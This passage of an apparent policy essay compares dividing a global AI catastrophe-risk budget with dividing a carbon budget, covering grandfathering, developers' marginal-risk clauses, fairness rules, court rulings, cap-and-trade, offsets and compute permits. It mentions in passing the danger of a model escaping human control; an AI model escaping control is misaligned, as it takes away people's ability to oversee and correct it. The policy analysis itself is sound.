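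X and Y could do the same. If all three doubled their hazard, their shares would not change, but the chance of catastrophe in the baseline year would rise from 11% to 21%. That risk would come before the 5% budget began.

A shorter baseline period makes this easier for a developer. If governments used only January as the baseline, Z could gain the same 0.0042 by adding 0.001 of hazard for one month.

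Z might not have to do anything dangerous, because its hazard is only an estimate, unlike a country's emissions. Z could tell the assessors about every alarming test result in the baseline year, then report much more confidence in its safeguards the year after. Its risk would appear to have halved even though nothing had changed.

No developer has faced such a rule, so this prediction rests only on incentives, and other incentives count against it. A company that looks dangerous may lose customers or face government action. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. A developer would have to value a larger allowance highly to accept those risks.

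Governments can prevent much of the gaming by choosing a baseline year that has already passed. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, used 1990. A seven-year-old baseline would be useless for AI because several of today's leading developers did not exist then, and even a two-year-old baseline would describe much weaker models. If governments kept updating the baseline, developers would again have a reason to keep their hazard high until the next update.

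### Marginal-risk clauses

Some developers' safety policies already include a related baseline rule, a *marginal-risk clause*, which counts only the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already cause. Like grandfathering, this rule takes the existing danger as given. But while grandfathering gives latecomers nothing, a marginal-risk clause lets them match the most dangerous model on the market and count their added risk as close to zero.

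OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company, under fairly careful conditions, to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents two companies from taking turns undercutting each other, but it still lets the least careful company determine how far the others may relax their safeguards.

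Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy scored 34% and the median was 18%. They warn that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several companies do, could weaken standards across the industry. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Without such a figure, outsiders have no fixed standard for detecting that weakening.

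In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached their danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if other leading companies stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

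A critic on LessWrong objects that marginal risks add up. If ten companies each add 1% risk in a month, together they add about 10%, although each can truthfully call its own contribution small. A company can also split one large step into several small ones that each look acceptable.

The problem gets worse if the models stay in use, because each month's additions become part of the next month's baseline. Suppose ten companies each release one model a month, every model adds 0.001 to the monthly hazard, and all of them stay in use. The industry's hazard is 0.01 in the first month, 0.02 in the second and 0.12 in the twelfth. The cumulative hazard for the year is 0.78, or a 54% chance of catastrophe. Every one of the 120 releases would have passed a test that allowed an added risk of 0.1% a month.

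The developers' reasons have some merit. OpenAI argues in its framework that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the risk once a rival has released a dangerous system without safeguards. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic gave a similar reason for possibly lowering its standards, which was that it would add little extra risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. A company that keeps expensive safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't, without making the world any safer.

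A marginal-risk clause is much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who wants help making a virus needs only one model that will give it. If X's model already does, Y's refusal achieves little, at least until X fixes its model and Y's becomes the easiest to misuse. But if the danger is that a model escapes human control, X's carelessness doesn't make Y's model any safer.

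The law may not stop a company from using such a clause. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, and Stelling and colleagues note that it sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own policy. A company that has written the exception into its policy can probably use it without violating anything.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, uses a stricter comparison. A company may skip independent outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". Any model on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without a full assessment under the code, which is grandfathering in the ordinary legal sense. But the company must know the reference model well, including its safeguards,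 and have no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. A newer model qualifies only after a full assessment has found its risk acceptable, so a competitor's reckless release doesn't by itself lower the standard.

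## What would a fair division look like?

Grandfathering gave the billion people of country A four times as much of the carbon budget as the four billion people of country C. Most proposals for a fairer division start from population instead of present emissions. They differ on whether past emissions should count and on how much more a country should do because it is rich.

### Equal shares per person

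Under an *equal per capita* rule, each country's share of the budget matches its share of the world's population:

share of country j = budget × (population of j ÷ world population)

In the example, dividing 130 billion tonnes of CO2 equally among 8 billion people gives each person 16.25 tonnes. Country A gets 16.25 billion tonnes, B 48.75 billion and C 65 billion, so A and C swap the shares they had under grandfathering. At current emission rates, A would use up its share in under ten months and C in 13 years.

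Oceans and forests absorb part of the CO2 that people emit. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued that everyone has an equal claim on this service because nobody owns it. They also objected to treating methane from a poor farmer's rice field as morally equivalent to exhaust from a rich family's car. The philosopher Peter Singer defended a similar rule in *One World* (2002), comparing the atmosphere to a giant sink into which a whole village pours its waste. His equal shares start from the present, which he thought generous to rich countries because it forgives their past emissions.

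But equal tonnes don't meet everyone's needs equally, because a family with long, dark winters needs more fuel than one on a mild coast. The shares also go to governments, and the rule doesn't require C's government to pass the benefit on to its poorest citizens.

Some critics worry that the rule would reward countries for having more children. Singer avoided this by tying shares to a United Nations population forecast. The choice of year matters little, since *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions* (Raupach and Davis, 2014) found that countries would have to cut emissions at nearly the same speed whether shares were based on the population in 2013 or a forecast for a world of nine billion.

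### Counting past emissions

If everyone has an equal claim on the atmosphere now, it is hard to see why people had unequal claims in 1950. The *equal cumulative per capita* rule therefore extends equal shares backwards. Hale, Halling and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Fairness and Growth*, start with a country's equal per capita share of the remaining budget. They then add up, year by year since 1850, the difference between what the country would have emitted with an equal share and what it did emit:

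share of j = equal per capita share + Σ (equal share of past emissions − actual past emissions)

Suppose that A has emitted 350 billion tonnes so far, B 200 billion and C 50 billion, and that their shares of the population have never changed. A has an eighth of the world's people, so its equal share of the 600 billion was 75 billion, and it emitted 275 billion more than that. Its final share is 16.25 − 275, or −258.75 billion tonnes. B emitted 25 billion less than its equal share and ends up with 73.75 billion. C emitted 250 billion less and ends up with 315 billion.

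A negative share means that A has already emitted more than its part of the total for past and future emissions. It has no allowance left and owes the others 258.75 billion tonnes. A could settle this debt by removing CO2 from the air, or by paying for cuts in B and C that leave some of their shares unused.

B's and C's shares add up to 388.75 billion tonnes, three times what the world can still emit. B and C can use their full shares without exceeding that limit only if A removes the excess CO2 from the atmosphere, which would take about 130 years at the current world rate of removal.

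Hale and colleagues find the same problem among real countries, with strongly negative shares for most advanced economies. They also simulate a future in which poorer countries reach rich-country incomes by 2050. The allowances some countries leave unused cover only 17% of the other countries' combined shortfall, or 38% if every country adopts rich countries' technology. Both figures assume a remaining budget of 500 billion tonnes, nearly four times the current estimate for 1.5°C.

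The main moral objection to counting early emissions is that most of the people responsible are dead and did not know they were doing harm. Defenders reply that the emitters' descendants still benefit from the railways, factories and savings that those emissions made possible. Starting the count in 1990, when the first IPCC report came out, would answer the objection about ignorance, but it would exclude 58% of all greenhouse gases emitted from the start of industrialisation to 2019.

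Researchers often compromise by discounting old emissions. Hale and colleagues use a discount of 2% a year, so a tonne emitted in 1900 counts for about 9% of a tonne emitted in 2022. *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (van den Berg, 2019) gives two reasons for discounting. Countries that industrialise late can make much more steel or cement per tonne of CO2, and some of the old CO2 has left the air. The first reason seems fair, but the second is weak because the warming remains even as the gas disappears.

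During the 1997 negotiations that led to the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed a different way to account for past emissions. It wanted to divide the required cuts among rich countries in proportion to how much each had contributed to global warming. Dividing the cuts instead of the carbon budget can produce very different results.

Suppose that without climate policy the three countries would keep emitting at today's rates, adding another 800 billion tonnes over 20 years. To stay within 130 billion, they have to cut 670 billion. A is responsible for 58% of past emissions, so it makes 58% of the cuts, or 391 billion tonnes. It would otherwise have emitted 400 billion, so it can still emit about 9 billion. B can emit 77 billion and C 44 billion.

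Now suppose C was going to double its emissions. The countries have to cut another 100 billion tonnes. A's part of that is 58 billion, so its share falls from 9 billion to −49 billion, although nothing about A has changed. C's share triples to 136 billion. A rule like this gives every country a reason to forecast high emissions for itself.

### Ability to pay and basic needs

The philosopher Henry Shue argued in 1993 that some people's *subsistence emissions*, from cooking and growing food, should take priority over other people's *luxury emissions*. He compared this to how people, even in an emergency, pawn their jewellery before they sell their blankets.

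Governments could apply this by reserving a minimum for everyone. If each person in the example needs 10 tonnes, the minimum takes 80 billion tonnes of the budget. Suppose they divide the other 50 billion in proportion to current emissions, as a concession to A. A would then get 35 billion tonnes in total, B 48.75 billion and C 46.25 billion.

But people need warmth, light and hospitals, and how many tonnes of emissions these require depends on technology. If solar panels become cheap enough, C's people may need few tonnes but a lot of money for panels.

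Ability-to-pay rules require larger cuts from countries that can better afford them. In van den Berg's version, a country with twice the world's average income per person must cut its emissions by a percentage 26% larger than the world average. If the world has to cut by 10%, that country cuts by 12.6%. The difference is small because each further cut costs more than the last, and the rule aims for similar costs as a share of national income.

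*Greenhouse Development Rights*, a framework from 2008, combines wealth with historical responsibility. It excludes income below about $7,500 per person a year, so people who earn less than that owe nothing, whichever country they live in. It then divides the world's emissions cuts among countries according to an index of their remaining income and past emissions. Each country's cuts are subtracted from its forecast emissions, as in the Brazilian method example, so rich countries with flat forecasts end up with allowances far below zero.

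### Meeting in the middle

In the early 1990s, the Global Commons Institute proposed *contraction and convergence*. Under this plan, world emissions shrink every year, while countries' shares move from what they emit now to equal amounts per person by an agreed date. The main attraction is that countries can adjust gradually. The main drawback is that shares are still largely based on past emissions in the early years, when total emissions are highest.

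Raupach and Davis simplify this into a formula with no dates in it:

share of j = (1 − w) × (share of world emissions) + w × (share of world population)

The weight w runs from 0 (grandfathering) to 1 (equal per capita). A has half of the emissions and an eighth of the people, so at w = 0.5 its share is 31.25%, or 40.6 billion tonnes. C has an eighth of the emissions and half of the people, so it gets the same amount. B gets 48.75 billion tonnes at any weight because its share of emissions equals its share of population.

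The formula shows how much the convergence date affects the division. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over six and a half years and shares converge only at the very end, the division is the same as with a w of one third. C gets 32.5 billion tonnes, half its equal per capita share. To match equal weights, shares would have to converge after about four years.

| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
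| Grandfathering | 65 | 48.75 | 16.25 |
| Contraction and convergence, converging at the end | 48.75 | 48.75 | 32.5 |
| Equal blend of emissions and population | 40.6 | 48.75 | 40.6 |
| 10 tonnes each, then current emissions | 35 | 48.75 | 46.25 |
| Equal per capita | 16.25 | 48.75 | 65 |
| Cuts divided by past emissions, at today's rates | 9 | 77 | 44 |
| Equal cumulative per capita | −258.75 | 73.75 | 315 |

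(All in billions of tonnes of CO2.)

Raupach and Davis think a blend is the most practical choice, because moving from grandfathering to equal weights helps poor regions much more than it hurts rich ones. With equal weights and an even chance of staying below 2°C, North America would have to cut emissions about 30% faster each year than under grandfathering, and Africa about 70% more slowly. Under pure equal per capita shares, North America would have to cut by more than 15% a year. China, like country B, is near the middle and would have to cut by about 8% a year under any weight.

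But there is no principled reason to choose 0.5. Van den Berg's study used the same value after surveying its own authors, who came from many countries, and tested 0.3 and 0.7 as alternatives. That is a sensible way to settle a research question, but country C might reasonably ask who was consulted.

### How far national shares differ

Van den Berg's study applied the main rules to real countries, using a world budget of roughly 1,000 billion tonnes for 2011–2100, which gives a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C.

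| Rule | United States | European Union | China and India together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandfathering | 160 billion tonnes | about 30 years of 2010 emissions | about 30 years of 2010 emissions |
| Equal cumulative per capita | below zero | about zero | about half of the world's budget |
| Greenhouse Development Rights | below −300 billion tonnes | below zero | more than 80% of the world's budget |

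Under Greenhouse Development Rights, India's share is 820 billion tonnes larger than the United States'. This implies about 500 billion tonnes for India and at least about 300 billion for China. India does worst under grandfathering, and China does worst under ability to pay because its income is already above the world average and forecasters expect it to keep growing.

Technical choices within a single rule can also change a country's budget by decades' worth of emissions. If Greenhouse Development Rights counts past emissions from 1990 instead of 1850, the EU and the United States each gain 90 to 100 billion tonnes and China loses 95 billion. Under ability to pay, India gains 40 billion if researchers compare incomes at market exchange rates instead of adjusting them for local prices. When van den Berg derived the US share under Greenhouse Development Rights from yearly emission paths,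 it was −150 billion tonnes instead of −300 billion.

The study also worked out the cheapest way to divide cuts among countries. For the United States, the EU and Japan, every rule except grandfathering gives a smaller budget than this plan does. A single world carbon price with no payments between countries would therefore favour rich countries more than almost any principle of fairness allows.

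In *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the sources of disagreement. In the short run, a country's fair share depends heavily on moral choices, such as which rule to use. Later, the temperature target and the world's cuts in gases other than CO2 matter more. If countries that couldn't meet their fair targets at home paid for cuts abroad, the payments would total between $0.5 trillion and $7.4 trillion in 2030. Some of the governments that would have to pay use fair-share formulas internally to decide how much climate finance to give, but according to Bansard, who leads the team that reports on climate talks for the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, they strongly oppose agreeing on a formula with everyone else.

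If each country chooses the rule it likes best, the shares add up to more than the budget. In the example, A would choose grandfathering and claim 65 billion tonnes, B would divide cuts by past emissions and claim 77 billion, and C would choose equal cumulative shares and claim 315 billion. Together they would claim 457 billion tonnes from a budget of 130 billion. Raupach and Davis suggest that each country should ask whether it could accept the result if all the others used its rule. A's rule passes that test arithmetically, since grandfathered shares add up to 130 billion, but C would be unlikely to accept the result.

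### What the courts have said

Courts have begun to ask countries to quantify their emissions limits without telling them which formula to use. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights heard a complaint from an association of older Swiss women who feared worsening heatwaves. The Swiss government said there was no established method for calculating a national carbon budget and it had not calculated one. The court doubted that a country could regulate emissions effectively without quantifying its limits, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". It found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

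The association had calculated that, with equal per capita shares from 2020, Switzerland could emit 440 million tonnes for a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. Under its planned cuts, Switzerland would use up this budget by around 2034. The court noted that Switzerland was allowing itself more than "even" an equal per capita rule would. The word "even" suggests the judges saw equal shares as the lenient end of the range for a rich country. They also said countries must act on the basis of equity and their own capabilities. But they left the choice of measures largely to governments, and lawyers still disagree about whether a country's budget must be a fair share under the ruling or just a stated figure.

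In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that countries must share the burden of dealing with climate change equitably. They should consider past and current emissions and each country's present means and circumstances. This makes a rule based on current emissions alone hard to justify. The court added that a country's status as developed or developing can change, which matters for countries like B that have industrialised since 1990.

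Countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement, but the court said that their discretion is limited, rejecting some countries' argument that the content was up to them. It said that each target must reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", and that all the targets together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. If A, B and C each picked its favourite rule, their combined targets would fail the second condition. The court gave no formula for meeting it.

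### Who could claim a share of AI risk?

Climate negotiators know that countries are the ones claiming shares of the carbon budget, since countries sign the treaties and answer for what people emit on their territory. With AI, it is unclear who should receive shares of the risk. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* lists the developer, the company that deploys a model, the user, and the suppliers of computers and training data as possible owners of the risk.

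The obvious choice is to divide the budget among developers. If governments split the 5% budget from the earlier example, a cumulative hazard of 0.051, equally among X, Y and Z, each gets 0.017. At their present hazards, X would use up its share in less than three months and Z in 17 months. If the careful newcomer W joins them, each share falls to 0.013. X's share would then run out about three weeks sooner, although W, with a twentieth of X's hazard, adds almost no danger.

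Equal shares work for people because nobody can become two people to get a second share, but a company can split. If X splits in half before W arrives, there are four companies, and X's two halves together hold 0.026, 50% more than X had. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* considers equal shares for each AI system, which would be even easier to exploit and would give a program that plans delivery routes the same allowance as one that designs viruses.

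States could claim shares for their people. Suppose all three developers are based in country A. With an eighth of the world's population, A gets 0.0064, which its developers would use up in less than three weeks. C gets 0.026 and has no developers. Its government could start one, but then the fair division would have created a new source of danger. It could also leave its share unused, which would make its people safer. By contrast, leaving a carbon share unused could mean that C doesn't build a hospital.

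Users also have a claim, but to the benefits of AI rather than the risk. A hospital wants a model that reads scans well, and it gains nothing from the chance that the model escapes human control.

The remaining option is to divide the budget among everyone exposed to the risk, which for a global catastrophe means everyone. *Risk Contracts* started from this idea and allowed 10⁻¹⁵ for each living person. Dividing a 5% budget among 8 billion people gives each person about 6 × 10⁻¹², over 6,000 times that allowance.

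### Benefit, safety and consent

Equal shares don't reflect what a developer does with its allowance. Suppose X provides 50% of the benefit people get from AI, Y 30% and Z 20%. The table compares shares by benefit with two other ways of dividing the same 0.051. In the last row, each developer's share is inversely proportional to its present hazard, so a developer half as dangerous gets twice as much.

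| Basis | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Benefit delivered | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Safety (inverse of hazard) | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.034 |

Dividing the budget in proportion to benefit wastes much of it, even though benefit is a good reason to accept a risk. Suppose X provides 50 units of benefit a month, Y 30 and Z 20. The whole budget would last X eight and a half months and produce about 430 units, but it would last Z 51 months and produce over 1,000. Governments that wanted the most benefit from a fixed total would give priority to Z, although it is the smallest developer, because it provides the most benefit per unit of hazard.

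A fair division would also need a measure of benefit. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) notes that cloud companies already meter and bill the use of their chips by the hour. But hours of computing don't measure benefit, because the same hour may go into a cancer drug or an advertisement. Revenue is no better, since it reflects what rich customers will pay. A farmer who has never used a chatbot also bears the same risk of extinction as the biggest customer.

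Allocating shares by safety would reverse the incentive that grandfathering creates, because a developer would gain by making its models less dangerous. But a safe developer needs little allowance. Z's share would last almost three years, and Z might be tempted to use it for something much riskier. A regulator would also have to judge safety from tests and near misses, since a clean record is weak evidence about models that haven't existed for long. Developers would report fewer near misses if those reports reduced their shares.

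*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* applies the ability-to-pay principle to AI in almost the opposite way. Developers with advanced safety teams would get smaller risk budgets, because they have the resources for more checks, and early-stage projects would get larger ones. Asking less of those who can't afford to cut makes sense in climate policy, but with AI it would give the largest risk budgets to those least able to use them safely. Ability to pay is a better guide to who should fund safety research. X might pay for Z's testing, for example, without either getting a larger share of the risk.

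Historical responsibility also works differently for AI risk, because A's past emissions leave less room for others, while a risk the world has survived does not. Governments could still deduct last year's hazard from X's future share to punish or deter recklessness, but the deduction would be a penalty, since X's past risk would not have used up any of the shared budget.

Consent seems the most natural basis for a fair division, because the people exposed to the risk are the ones who could die, but giving each of them a veto would let any one of 8 billion people reduce the budget to zero. In climate cases, courts have given those affected a say but not a veto. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to publish the information people need to assess their risks and to have procedures for taking their views into account. The International Court of Justice says that a careful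 state assesses risks and, where appropriate, notifies and consults other countries.

Consent also gives little basis for choosing between X, Y and Z. Everyone on Earth is exposed to all three, so people who accept a 1% risk from one have no obvious reason to refuse the same risk from another, unless they trust it less or expect less benefit from it. They can reasonably claim a say in whether the total risk should be 5%, 0.05% or zero.

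### An equal right to emit and an equal right to endanger

A person's equal share of the 1.5°C budget, 16.25 tonnes, would warm the planet by about seven trillionths of a degree. An equal share of a 5% AI risk would be about a six-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe. The two numbers are similar, but if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, each person's share of the risk would amount to 0.05 expected deaths, so dividing the risk equally is an odd way to be fair.

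Carbon emissions also kill people, through heat and floods, so a right to emit and a right to create AI risk both permit harm. The International Court of Justice derives countries' climate duties partly from an older duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, which requires a country to use all the means reasonably available to it. A country can't meet that duty just by showing that it kept to a quota of harm smaller than its neighbour's.

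The better case for equal emission rights is that, for now, almost nobody can cook, travel or keep warm without emitting something, so people who get no share lose things that everyone needs. But nobody needs to risk a global catastrophe to live, and most people could not use a right to do so if they had one. People accept small risks from one another, as drivers do, but each driver also gets to use the road. A right to build frontier AI is worth something to a few companies and perhaps a dozen governments, while everyone else only bears the risk.

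The people of C could still have a serious complaint if all the developers were in A. They would bear half of the expected deaths and might get little of the money. A might also gain enough power over them to dictate how they live. An equal share of the hazard would help only if C used it to build a rival, which would put its own people in more danger. A's developers could answer much of the complaint by sharing their profits and giving C access to their models on equal terms. The developers would also have to give C some control over what they build to protect it from A's power.

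## Could shares be bought and sold?

If governments divided an AI risk budget among countries by population, country C could sell its share to developers in country A and build hospitals with the money. The sale would also expose C's people to more danger than leaving the share unused.

Carbon markets already allow shares to be bought and sold, and the 2016 risk contracts borrowed the idea. Trade makes a limit on emissions much cheaper to meet, but it's less clear that trade would make a limit on catastrophe risk cheaper to meet without changing the risk itself.

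### How trade makes a cap cheaper

Under *cap-and-trade*, a government limits total emissions (the cap) and issues one permit for each tonne. Every company must hand in enough permits to cover its emissions, and companies may buy and sell permits.

Suppose a power station and a steelworks each emit 100,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, and the government wants to cut their combined emissions to 120,000 tonnes. At the power station, the cost of cutting one more tonne rises by €1 with every 1,000 tonnes cut, so the 40,000th tonne costs €40. At the steelworks it rises three times as fast, so the 40,000th tonne costs €120.

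If the government orders each company to cut 40,000 tonnes, the power station spends €0.8 million and the steelworks €2.4 million. Suppose the government instead gives each of them 60,000 permits. The steelworks would pay almost €120 to avoid cutting its last tonne, and the power station would cut another tonne for a little over €40. Both gain by trading until cutting one more tonne would cost each of them €60. By then the power station has cut 60,000 tonnes and sold 20,000 permits, and the steelworks has cut 20,000 tonnes.

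Total emissions are still 120,000 tonnes, but the two companies have spent €2.4 million on cuts instead of €3.2 million. After the steelworks pays €1.2 million for its permits, it is €0.6 million better off than under the order, and the power station is €0.2 million better off. The government didn't have to know what either company's cuts would cost.

### Does it matter who gets the permits?

The economist David Montgomery proved in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972) that, under certain conditions, companies make the same cuts no matter who receives the permits at the start. The table shows this for the two companies, with permits at €60 throughout.

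| Who gets the 120,000 permits | Power station emits | Steelworks emits | Power station's net cost | Steelworks' net cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half each | 40,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes | €0.6 million | €1.8 million |
| All to the steelworks | 40,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes | €4.2 million | gains €1.8 million |
| All to the power station | 40,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes | gains €3.0 million | €5.4 million |
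| Government auctions them | 40,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes | €4.2 million | €5.4 million |

This result is convenient for anyone dividing a carbon budget. A government can give extra permits to whichever industry is threatening to block the law, and total emissions stay the same. The choice between grandfathering and equal shares becomes an argument about money.

The result fails if a company's later behaviour affects how many free permits it gets, or if finding a trading partner costs a lot. It also fails if one company is big enough to move the price, as Robert Hahn showed in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984). With about 10,000 industrial installations in the European Union's scheme, few of them could gain much by hoarding permits. In a market with three AI developers, the largest could buy up the permits a rival needed, and might value putting that rival out of business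 far more than the permits themselves.

Montgomery also considered where pollution ends up. If the steelworks stood upwind of a town and the power station downwind, the trade above would make the town's air worse even though total emissions stayed the same. He proposed a separate set of permits for each affected place. CO2 doesn't need separate permits, because a tonne causes the same warming wherever a company emits it. AI hazard might need them, because the risk a developer adds depends on who else is developing AI and whether their models share a flaw.

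### Fixing the price or the quantity

If the government had instead taxed emissions at €60 a tonne, the two companies would have made the same cuts. The two policies have different results when the government is wrong about costs. Suppose every cut costs twice as much as expected. Under the tax, the companies cut only 40,000 tonnes and emit 160,000. Under the cap, they still emit 120,000, but the permit price rises to €120.

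Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). For small errors, the advantage of a tax over a cap is roughly

σ² × (c − d) / 2c²

Here c is how fast the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as companies cut more, d is how fast the harm from one more tonne rises as they emit more, and σ² measures the government's uncertainty about costs. A tax is better than a cap if c is larger than d. If fish in a lake die once factories discharge more than 130,000 tonnes of waste, d is very large around that point, so a cap is better.

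Weitzman's test concerns *expected* harm. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of V, a cumulative hazard of H causes an expected loss of V × (1 − e^(−H)), and a little more hazard adds V × e^(−H) per unit. That rate is almost constant while the risk is small. After a 5% risk, the next bit of hazard does 95% as much expected harm as the first bit did. The harm from an AI catastrophe would be enormous, but the expected harm per unit of hazard doesn't jump as the total risk passes 5%. This makes the case different from the dying fish, so on this test a tax on hazard is better than a cap.

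The tax would have to be very large to match the harm. If you value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, human extinction would cost $8 quadrillion. A developer with a hazard of 0.01 a month would then owe $80 trillion a month, about two thirds of what the world economy produces in a year. Even a one-in-a-million hazard would cost $8 billion a month. A tax that high would work much like a ban. A developer might be able to pay $10 billion for a month at 0.01, but setting the tax at that level would mean valuing everyone and everything at $1 trillion, and the richest developers could take as much risk as they found profitable.

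A regulator might also have to tax something easier to measure than hazard, such as a model's capability. Expected harm could then rise steeply with capability. In Gan's scenario, most of the hazard comes in the upper half of the capability range, so a capability tax set slightly too low could let developers reach the most dangerous levels. This favours a cap over a tax, at least for capability.

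### What happened in Europe

The cap in the EU's Emissions Trading System went badly wrong at first but later recovered. In its first period, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued more permits than companies needed. When companies published their first audited emissions in 2006, the price roughly halved within weeks. By late 2007 permits were almost worthless, because companies couldn't save them for the next period.

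The next cap was tighter, but the 2008 financial crisis closed factories and cut emissions while the supply of permits stayed the same. Companies also used about a billion credits from projects outside the EU. Murray's *EU confirms two per cent reduction in ETS emissions* reported that the number of surplus permits had doubled in one year to almost two billion, enough to cover more than 18 months of emissions at today's rate. In 2013 the price fell below €5 a tonne, too low to make many companies change anything.

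The EU then tightened the scheme. The cap fell by 1.7% a year until 2020 and has fallen by 4.3% a year since 2024. These are percentages of a fixed starting amount, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes each year and eventually reaches zero. In 2019 the EU added a reserve that takes permits off the market when there are too many and releases them when there are too few. The reserve has removed over 3 billion permits since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026).

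Dwyer notes that the price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80. S&P Global's *European carbon prices hover near Eur73/mt as policy jitters ease* (2026) puts it at about €73 in April 2026. OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* reports that in July it fell by more than a euro in a day, to €79.51, after press reports of plans for extra free permits. Auctions raised €43.2 billion in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026).

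Emissions in the scheme fell by 2% in 2025, to about 1.16 billion tonnes (Silva, 2026, *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%*). They have fallen by over 50% since 2005 (European Commission, 2026, *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review*). To estimate how much the scheme itself reduced emissions, the Grantham Research Institute (2026) at the London School of Economics compared industrial sites in the scheme with similar sites outside it. It estimated that the scheme cut industrial emissions by 41% between 2021 and 2023, or around 800 million tonnes a year. The sample was mostly small companies, so the figure for the whole scheme is less certain than the comparison itself.

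A weak economy can also lower emissions. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributes most of the 5.5% fall in German industry's emissions in 2025 to weak business. But the cap seems to have reduced emissions too, and a co-author of the London study said its effect grew significantly as the cap tightened, according to the Grantham Research Institute.

A working cap is also expensive for the companies under it, and they have pushed back. Under the current rules, the cap would reach zero around 2039. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the cap's decline from 2031, which would delay zero until about 2048, according to Agence Europe. Dwyer reports a WWF estimate that the change would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes, while a Green member of the European Parliament put the figure at 1.4 billion. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market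 reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise with concessions on free allowances and foreign credits.

The EU took more than a decade to fix the first mistakes in its carbon market, but no single bad year could have caused irreversible harm. If an AI regulator issued twice as many permits as it should have, developers could use them all before anyone discovered the error.

### Offsets

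An *offset* is a credit for reducing emissions somewhere else. A steelworks might pay for a wind farm in a country with no emissions cap and count the avoided tonnes against its own emissions. This is cheap, and it does the climate no harm if the wind farm would not otherwise exist.

It is difficult to prove that an offset project would not have gone ahead without the credits. A foolish permit trade between two companies under the same cap costs one of them money but leaves total emissions unchanged, whereas a bad offset raises the total. If the steelworks in the example buys 20,000 credits from a wind farm that its owners would have built anyway, the two companies emit 140,000 tonnes under a cap of 120,000.

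In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Probst, Toetzke and colleagues examined projects that had issued carbon credits for nearly a billion tonnes. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The proportion was 11% for projects that gave people more efficient cooking stoves, and they found no significant reduction from Chinese wind farms.

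Credits can also make people pollute more. Factories that make a common refrigerant produce HFC-23 as waste, a gas that warms the planet more than 10,000 times as much as the same weight of CO2. Destroying it is cheap, so factories could earn a great deal from credits for doing so. Schneider and Kollmuss found in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (2015) that plants raised their production of waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for destroying them.

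The EU stopped accepting foreign credits after 2020 but may accept them again. The Commission's July proposal would allow up to 260 million tonnes of "high-integrity" credits from 2036, though OPIS notes that people still disagree about what counts as high quality. The Commission also found that CORSIA, the international scheme under which airlines buy offsets, had not been strengthened enough. It proposed covering more international flights with its own permits.

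### Permits for computing power

Most proposals for AI permits avoid trading risk directly. In a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Joel Christoph proposes trading the compute that developers use to train their most powerful models. A regulator would decide which training runs are "high-stakes" and cap their total compute over a given period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could resell them. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying.

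The permits would be *risk-weighted*. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier:

permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Christoph doesn't propose a scale for the multiplier. Suppose it runs from 0.5 for the safest developers to 2 for the most careless, and one developer at each extreme plans a run that uses 20 units of compute. The safest developer needs 10 permits and the most careless needs 40. At $50 million a permit, the careless developer's permits cost $1.5 billion more, which would pay for a lot of safety work.

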